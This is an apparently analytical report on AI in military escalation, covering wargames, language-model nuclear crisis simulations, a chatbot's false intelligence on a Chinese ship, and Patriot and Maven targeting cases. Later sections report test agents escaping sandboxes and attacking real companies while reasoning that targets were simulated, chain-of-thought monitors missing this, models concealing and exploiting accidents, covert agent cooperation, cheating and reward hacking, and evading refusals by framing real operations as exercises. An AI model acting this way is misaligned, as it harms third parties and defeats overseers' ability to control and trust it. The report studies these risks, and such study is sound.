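Published rules for unmanned vehicles might make their strange behaviour easier to interpret. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a game about the South China Sea, set six years in the future, with large unmanned fleets on both sides. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran it with the Hoover Institution. Existing rules for ships and aircraft fit unmanned fleets badly. Some call for round-the-clock lookouts, which a vessel without a crew can't provide. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should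 adopt new safety rules for their unmanned vehicles even if China refused to, or agreed and cheated. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argues that the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway.

If Chinese officers knew those rules, they would have some reason to suspect a malfunction when an American drone broke them. They might instead conclude that the United States had dropped the rules because it was about to attack. The players' advice is sensible, but the game did not test which reaction is more likely.

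### An adviser that was too cautious

In RAND's and Hoover's games, people decided what the AI would do, but George Mason University used a real model in its December 2023 game. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how two committees playing deputy-level American officials handled the same crisis over Taiwan. Nine people, many of them former officials, sat on one committee. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model with no special training for the task, played all nine roles on the other. University staff played China against each committee separately, over three turns of about 40 minutes. They had adapted the scenario from an earlier Hoover game, so it also had new weapons for Taiwan and shots fired at an American helicopter. The similarity between the two crises is therefore not independent evidence of how a real one would start.

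At the start, Chinese vessels surrounded a disabled American destroyer. The human committee authorized lethal force if that was the only way to get help to the ship. GPT-4's orders limited the fleet to defensive action against direct threats. When China moved to block trade routes and jammed communications, the human committee threatened to escort merchant ships through the strait and ordered a cyber operation to stop the jamming. GPT-4 recommended stronger cyber defences, diplomacy and limited sanctions. The options included tactical and strategic nuclear strikes, but neither the human committee nor GPT-4 recommended one.

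GPT-4's restraint did not calm the crisis. China pulled back its forces and reopened military contacts when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that Taiwan holds, and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan itself. The people playing China said afterwards that they had thought the human committee was more serious and more willing to use force. They were wrong about the small islands, which the human committee had decided it could not defend, while GPT-4 had recommended preparing a rapid military response. But GPT-4 made that recommendation only in the last turn, too late to change their impression.

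The result counts against the claim that AI systems always push towards escalation. It also weakens the case that a restrained AI system makes a crisis safer, because an opponent may take restraint for weakness and attack. One game per committee can't establish either point, and Jaffer and Jones list several problems with the experiment. Americans played China, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. That committee may have seemed more dangerous to them because they heard people argue about using force, whereas the model sent a tidy list of recommendations. A later comparison of 214 experts with language models had far more players.

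GPT-4 was also unreliable. In the first turn it ranked goals for only four of the nine officials, and it kept the safety of American personnel as its top priority even after the destroyer was moving again. Jaffer and Jones could not tell whether its caution came from the instructions, the training data or built-in safeguards. GPT-4 did suggest ideas that the human committee had not raised, including evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. The human players said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if anyone had raised them.

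Unlike a battlefield agent, GPT-4 was advising a committee whose possible goals included resolving the crisis peacefully and preventing a wider war, and nobody scored it on winning. Arden told its agent to open a strait in ten days. A model that is cautious as an adviser might choose very differently under those orders.

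## Simulated crises with language models in command

GPT-4 played the George Mason crisis only once, so its caution there could have been typical or a fluke. When language models play every side, games cost little to run, so researchers can repeat them many times. Several groups have done this since 2024. In most of their games, the models act as national leaders who control nuclear weapons, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent like Arden's, which commands ships, drones and missiles.

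### Eight nations and 214 experts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight invented nations, each run by a separate copy of the same language model. Every simulated day for two weeks, each nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

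The researchers scored every action on a scale from minus 2 for a calming step to 60 for a nuclear attack, with non-nuclear violence at 28. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen. No model significantly reduced tensions from any starting point.

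Developers had trained four of the models to follow instructions and avoid harm. Of these, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose a nuclear attack for about 7% of its actions and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." The gap suggests that training can make nuclear use much rarer, though all five models are now long out of date.

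*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which played the same game separately. Each team advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. In the first move, the players set rules for a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and in the second move the players decided how to handle China's reaction. The 21 actions available over the two moves included conventional strikes but no nuclear ones.

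GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, choosing each about as often as they did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Where the models differed from the experts, they were not always more aggressive. All three were more likely to hold fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. After a first move meant to calm the crisis, the experts still turned aggressive on the second move about 65% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

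The president had given the players three priorities, in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. The researchers also ran the game without these priorities. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels with the priorities than without them, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 didn't fire more often with them, but it was less likely to choose the options for holding fire. This matters for anyone writing orders for a battlefield agent, because a sensible list of priorities that puts the safety of one's own forces first can make a model more aggressive.

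The models were also poor stand-ins for human staffs because their choices did not change significantly when the researchers told them that every member of a team was a strict pacifist, or that every member was an aggressive sociopath.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a more detailed simulated crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, one with more warheads and better technology, the other with a much larger army. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

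On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same moment, without seeing the other's move. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these options, but Payne gave each one a number for scoring and analysis. The most important options are below.

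| Value | Option | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Return to start line | Forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort | All-out conventional war |
| 175 | Nuclear posturing | Tactical nuclear weapons move forward |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of worse |
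| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | A demand for surrender, with major cities as targets |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Preparations for a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | An attack on the capital and other cities |

The side that chose the higher option gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games could run up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

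Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a mere signal, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. The simulation told the affected side, but not its opponent, that this was an accident.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four it played against the other models. Its opponents' private notes show that they came to expect this restraint and exploited it, much as the people playing China did with GPT-4 in the George Mason game. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance only about 3% of the time.

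GPT-5.2 won by escalating. Payne recorded the highest option it reached in each game, and the median rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. A deadline can change the best plan in the same way for an agent without nuclear weapons, as it did when Arden's agent had ten days instead of twenty.

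Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline, so the effect depends on the model. The deadline games also differed in other ways. In one, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that their regime faced destruction and "all options must be considered", in a sentence that also mentioned the nuclear taboo. Payne acknowledges that he therefore can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. But he reports that in earlier rounds, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that its survival depended on striking first. This makes it more likely that the deadline itself mattered.

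### Three all-out wars, two by accident

The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached the main nuclear thresholds. Each model's game against itself counts twice, once for each side.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose to destroy cities, although the last column makes it look like the model most willing to. In one game it chose 950, a final warning, and the accident rule pushed it up one rung to all-out war. In another it chose 725, a campaign of tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule pushed it up three rungs. The paper's main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 didn't choose all-out war, although a few footnotes say it did. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out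 war, on the fourth turn of a game that rewarded striking first.

Even without the accidents, GPT-5.2's choice of 725 was a decision to fire several nuclear weapons. The accidents also don't explain most of the deadline effect. Replacing the two accidents with the options GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers its median in deadline games from 900 to about 790, assuming no other accident set the highest level in a game. Claude's clean record was partly luck, because an accident of two rungs would have turned any of its threats at 850 into all-out war.

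Eighteen of the 21 games had at least one accident. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents when this happened, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion, and the models on the other side treated the accidents as deliberate. This is worrying for a war between automated forces, where an honest explanation might prevent retaliation. But these models were hiding accidents from an enemy, so the games don't show that an agent would hide a malfunction from its own commanders.

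Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model used them. The mildest choice any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules partly explain it, because a side that conceded would lose territory and gain nothing in return. The scoring gave no credit for peace, which a real government might value enough to make concessions.

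### Where the 95% comes from

Most people who heard about Payne's study heard that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, the figure announced in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. The press went further and described strikes rather than threats, as in Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

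Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of games, and later that tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games. Each figure corresponds to 20 of 21 games. The game without nuclear use was probably the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

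The headlines therefore have a basis in the paper, but it defines nuclear "use" broadly. Payne counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no launch. On three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a tactical weapon. The count also includes actions that the accident rule had raised to that level. The number of games with a deliberate nuclear strike could be somewhat lower than 20. The two sides also made about 31 choices between them per game on average, and one at 450 or above was enough to put the game in the 95%. Even with these corrections, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

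### One question at a time

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026. It contains 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in a crisis or war. In those scenarios, the model must choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was deciding and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each version five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

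In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, with two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, at the two ends of the range. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. On average, the models picked a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

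GPT-5.2 was in both the benchmark and Payne's games, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the benchmark results look so much milder. Part of the difference is that the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne's results count whole games. Suppose two sides play for 16 turns, about the average in Payne's tournament, and each has an 8% chance per turn of threatening or using nuclear weapons, the benchmark's lowest rate. At least one nuclear threat or strike would then occur in about 93% of games. If each side instead had a 1.9% chance per turn of using a nuclear weapon, the benchmark's highest rate, nuclear use would occur in about 46% of games. These figures are rough because they treat each choice as independent, which real choices within a game are not, but they show how a small risk per decision can become a large one over a campaign.

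The rest of the difference probably comes from the situations themselves. A benchmark question has no opponent who has just attacked and no final turn, so a model loses nothing by answering "no escalation". In Payne's games, it would lose ground. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to a system that answers a staff officer's occasional question. Payne's games are closer to an agent that runs a campaign, which also has to make a long series of decisions against an opponent who fights back.

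### Losing the war without losing the state

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, offers another reason to doubt that abstract games like Payne's reveal much about real escalation. Leo Keay, a doctoral student at King's College London, gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from exercises with people, then ran specific scenarios hundreds of times. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when their government or country was about to collapse, and that use usually remained limited.

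*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) gives figures from what appears to be the same project. GPT-5.1 controlled both sides of a war over Taiwan in 2030, and each version of the scenario was run 100 times. In the basic version, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China in about 15%. Only 2% ended in catastrophic escalation. In another version, the researchers had the United States use nuclear weapons against the Chinese invasion force early in the war. China replied with tactical nuclear weapons in about a quarter of those runs, and an all-out exchange followed in about 14%.

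The simulations' results get only weak support from their agreement with exercises involving people, which Keay points out. The researchers had given the model data from their own tabletop exercise, which they had designed to bring nuclear escalation into the war, as Keay and Peters (2026) explain in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*. One model also controlled both sides, so neither could really surprise the other. The Heritage Foundation, which published the figures, uses them to argue for more American tactical nuclear weapons in the region.

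A separate CSIS game with human players provides better support. According to the Taipei Times (2024), pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when teams playing China faced defeat. The game did not measure how likely either side was to use them.

If defeat in the region is the trigger, a battlefield agent could cause nuclear use by doing its job well. Arden's agent might leave all three radars alone and still win the strait so quickly that Velia's leader saw a tactical nuclear weapon as the only way to avoid losing the war. Careful targeting would not remove that danger. Someone would also have to decide how completely Arden should win, and whether to leave Velia a way to stop fighting without humiliation.

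### Games that reward aggression

Payne's rules favour aggression by giving territory to the side that chooses the higher option and by counting mutual destruction only when both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. If only one side attacks the other's cities, it can win outright, with no retaliation from submarines or surviving missiles. No real leader could expect to escape retaliation from a country with hundreds of warheads.

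This is a serious objection to treating the models as substitutes for presidents. It is weaker for an agent like Arden's, which is also scored only on winning. The score also doesn't explain everything the models did, since GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint while losing open-ended games that had the same rules about territory.

The simulated leaders also have no voters or cabinet, no generals who might refuse an order, and no families in the cities they put at risk. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. This makes the games realistic for a battlefield agent, which wouldn't face an election or fear for its family either, but a poor guide to how Velia's human leader would respond.

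The models' answers are also unstable. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also vary with the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. Since each of Payne's models played only 13 games, his descriptions of their personalities, such as Claude as a "calculating hawk", may not hold up in more games. The instability is itself a concern for a commander, who can learn little from a single successful test because an agent that spares a radar in one test may destroy it in the next.

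The models may also have been acting out the roles they were given. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini, which Payne calls "the madman", often wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability, but Claude wrote something similar when it played that leader. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which suggests that the briefing explains only part of the behaviour.

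Whether a model knows it is playing a game could matter even more. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model might therefore be more careful in a real war than in these tests. But Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation, and the models still escalated, although those with safety training rarely used nuclear weapons. An armed force could also get around a model's refusal by describing a real operation as an exercise.

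### The missing test

These simulations leave a large gap because they put models in the position of Velia's leader, deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Arden's agent would never face that choice. The models in the simulations by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues controlled nuclear weapons themselves, and those in the benchmark advised a state that had them.

Lamparth and colleagues came closest to testing an agent like Arden's, because their players had no nuclear options. But the models advised a president rather than directing a campaign, and the organizers had written China's responses in advance. No published test appears to put a model in command of conventional forces alone and measure whether its decisions push a nuclear-armed opponent towards using nuclear weapons.

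No published crisis simulation appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Payne expected this and called for larger tournaments that follow each new generation of models. A stronger model may be better at predicting what will frighten an opponent, which would be equally useful for avoiding that fear and for exploiting it.

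In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne accepts that nobody is giving nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but he expects armed forces to use AI soon in combat decisions "lower down the escalation ladder". Researchers could test that use directly by giving a model Arden's orders and mentioning the radar's missile-warning role somewhere in its intelligence files. Experienced officials could play Velia's leader without knowing whether each attack came from a model or a human staff. The researchers could then change only the deadline to see whether time pressure makes the model more likely to attack the radar, and how much closer that brings the officials to launching.

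## Incidents with real AI systems

Real incidents involving AI lack the artificial conditions of war games and simulations, but reporters often learn only part of what happened. The closest known case involving AI and two nuclear-armed states came in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An analyst got a wrong answer from a chatbot, but no AI agent was in command of anything.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

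Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false finding that the cargo included the nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

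Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials only then looked closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

This account depends on four sources CNN did not name, only two of whom described the preparations to board. One of the four called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Later stories, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it.

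That last claim is hard to judge. In 1993 the United States insisted, based on faulty intelligence, that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. Beijing was furious, but neither side fired a shot. A forced boarding in 2026 would have been riskier, because the United States was fighting a war nearby and its troops might have killed Chinese sailors. But boarding a ship that was not part of China's nuclear forces would have given Chinese leaders little reason to fear a disarming attack. A serious crisis was plausible, but nuclear use would have required many more steps.

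People gave every order in the incident. A person asked the question, a person sent out the report, and commanders launched the aircraft. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, sees the incident as a warning to anyone who expects a human in the loop to act as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be false.

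The small number of missiles gave Petrov a clue that the warning was false. The officers who read the report on the ship may have had no comparable clue. The second use of AI probably made matters worse, because a report in the standard format usually means that an analyst has weighed the sources, but a chatbot can produce that format even when no one has. Officers would probably have asked more questions about a raw chatbot answer.

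A human check stopped the operation late, when the aircraft were already flying but could still turn around. Arden may be unable to recall the cruise missiles that its agent fires at a radar, and Velia's leader has ten minutes to respond to them. CNN also found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information that AI produces, so whether anyone checks a report in time may depend on which office it came from.

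### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers put too much trust in automated systems long before chatbots existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aviators. The Patriot followed fixed rules and classified targets faster than its crews could check them.

On 23 March the system at a battery near the Kuwaiti border misidentified a British Tornado returning to base as a radar-seeking missile, and the crew decided to fire. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to make that decision. The system's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad, and the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed as well.

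On 2 April the Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later studied the shootdowns, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without ordering them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It did more than the officer had ordered. The word "launched" in the understanding between Trump and Xi raises the same problem on a larger scale.

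Between the two shootdowns, a machine error caused a friendly Patriot radar to lock on to an American F-16. The pilot had good reason to think the plane was in danger and fired a missile that hit the radar, though nobody was hurt. Velia's officers would be in a worse position than that pilot, because Arden really is their enemy.

This kind of mistake is hard to avoid when real threats are rare. A US Defense Science Board task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If an automated system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so roughly 30% of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that knows the system is right about 99.99% of flights could easily trust its alarms far too much. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight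 and control of the system's major actions, but the Tornado's loss shows that control does little for a crew with one minute to decide and no other source of information.

### Choosing targets in the Iran war

In 2026, AI helped the American military choose thousands of targets in its war with Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the language model Claude, running inside Palantir's targeting platform Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Peter W. Singer, a scholar of war and technology, writes in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks.

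At 1,000 targets a day, a new one arrives about every minute and a half. Checking each for half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 42 analysts each working a twelve-hour shift. A large military could find that many people, but only if it had planned to. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

In late February a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. American investigators considered US forces likely responsible. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, traces the strike to outdated US information that classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop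 targets. Officials later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

None of the reported findings shows that AI suggested the school as a target. Commanders had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a strike, but it is unclear whether they used it. Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The evidence so far points to neglected records and a failure to check them. AI may have made that failure more likely by speeding up the campaign, but nobody has shown this publicly.

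The same gap in the records could be dangerous in the strait. Arden's intelligence service might know that the coastal radars also watch for ballistic missiles. If it keeps that fact in a database the agent can't search, the agent will treat the radars as ordinary naval equipment, even if its score includes a heavy penalty for frightening Velia. Some targeting experts hope AI will prevent such mistakes by comparing the official database with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check could well have saved the school, but it would help less with a radar's second role, which a government may keep secret and public maps are unlikely to show.

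The strike on the school provides little evidence about nuclear thresholds, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The same kind of error in a war with China or Russia could hit something a nuclear-armed leader depends on.

### Test agents that reached real systems

AI agents that choose their own steps have caused a different set of incidents, all outside the military. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, notes OpenAI's July disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before they attacked the company Hugging Face. In a separate British safety test, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions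 online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also describes signs of deception.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of its own cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

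In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because much of the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked described the internet as part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that real computers then installed. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model that had not spent hours on the task, and these were much more likely to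 recognize that a system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was looking at a copy of it. It later recognized its mistake and stopped the attack, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that it had permission, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

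Anthropic found no agent pursuing goals beyond its assigned task in the four incidents, and no attempt to conceal evidence or work with other agents. A later search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other incident of similar severity. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before doing so, the newer models always stated that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to what they would do to a real target.

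### Mistaking a real war for practice

Suppose Arden's agent has fought 100,000 simulated campaigns and expects to fight one real one. Before it considers any evidence, the odds that the present war is real are 1 to 100,000. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely in a real war as in an exercise would raise the odds only to 1 to 100, or about 1%. An unbiased agent could therefore treat a real war as practice. Nobody has shown that AI agents use their training history to estimate odds in this way, but Anthropic's findings suggest that hours of work toward a goal could lower the estimate further.

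Armed forces want exercises to be realistic, so they copy the radio traffic, sensor faults and casualty reports of a real war. Each improvement makes it harder for the agent to tell an exercise from a war. A rule to spare a radar because attacking it might make people panic is good only if the agent follows it even when it thinks those people might not exist.

Anthropic's models were falsely told that they were in a simulation, whereas Arden would presumably tell its agent truthfully that the war was real. But trainers often describe practice as real to make it more useful, as Rivera and colleagues did with their simulated leaders. An agent that had been told this before thousands of exercises would have little reason to believe it in a real war.

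The closest military parallel is an exercise accidentally connected to live equipment. Arden might rehearse jamming Velia's radars on a network that still controls a real jammer. Velia would then notice the jamming before Arden did. On 9 November 1979, the reverse happened and a simulated attack appeared real. A training scenario got into the American missile-warning system, which displayed it as a large Soviet attack. Staff checked other sensors and found no missiles.

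Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies a related difficulty in making AI safe for nuclear decisions: peacetime data differ from crisis data. More realistic simulations might narrow that gap, but they might also make an agent more likely to treat a real crisis as another simulation.

Officers who read an agent's explanations might not catch the error. Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on records of its incidents. One type, which examined the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. An officer who asks Arden's agent to justify a strike on a radar could receive an equally convincing explanation that the strike is part of an exercise.

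### How much cheating varies between models

The Claude incidents were unusual, but agents often take forbidden shortcuts on more ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

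Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so rates can differ widely even between models from one developer. An armed force that tests one model carefully and then replaces it with the newest release, as the January 2026 Pentagon strategy encourages, may get an agent that behaves quite differently.

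Even at the lowest rate, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks. Most cheats would be harmless in a war, but a long campaign would give an agent many opportunities to find a harmful one.

Working in groups can make agents cheat more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

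Suppose Arden has a hundred agents that share a planning log. If an officer rejects one agent's plan to frighten Velia, other agents might propose similar plans after reading it in the log. Vaid's agents were trying to pass automated checks, so it is unknown whether military plans would spread the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and warns that a model pursuing a goal by unauthorized means could cause harm in high-stakes uses. But a low cheating rate would not make Arden's agent safe. An agent that never cheated would still choose the gambit, because doing so doesn't require breaking a rule or gaming a scoring system.

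### Whether AI or people would start the war

Singer argues in AI Frontiers that AI will not start a nuclear war because no government will let it decide to launch. In Singer's view, political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to share power. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

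He does think AI makes it more likely that people will start one. Governments can count an opponent's ships but can't easily measure how good its AI is, so they may overestimate the threat or their own advantage. They may also believe that AI favours whoever strikes first, much as leaders in 1914 wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. New manoeuvring missiles, which Singer says use AI-enabled guidance, could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

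The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin put more of the responsibility on AI. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2026, they argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis.

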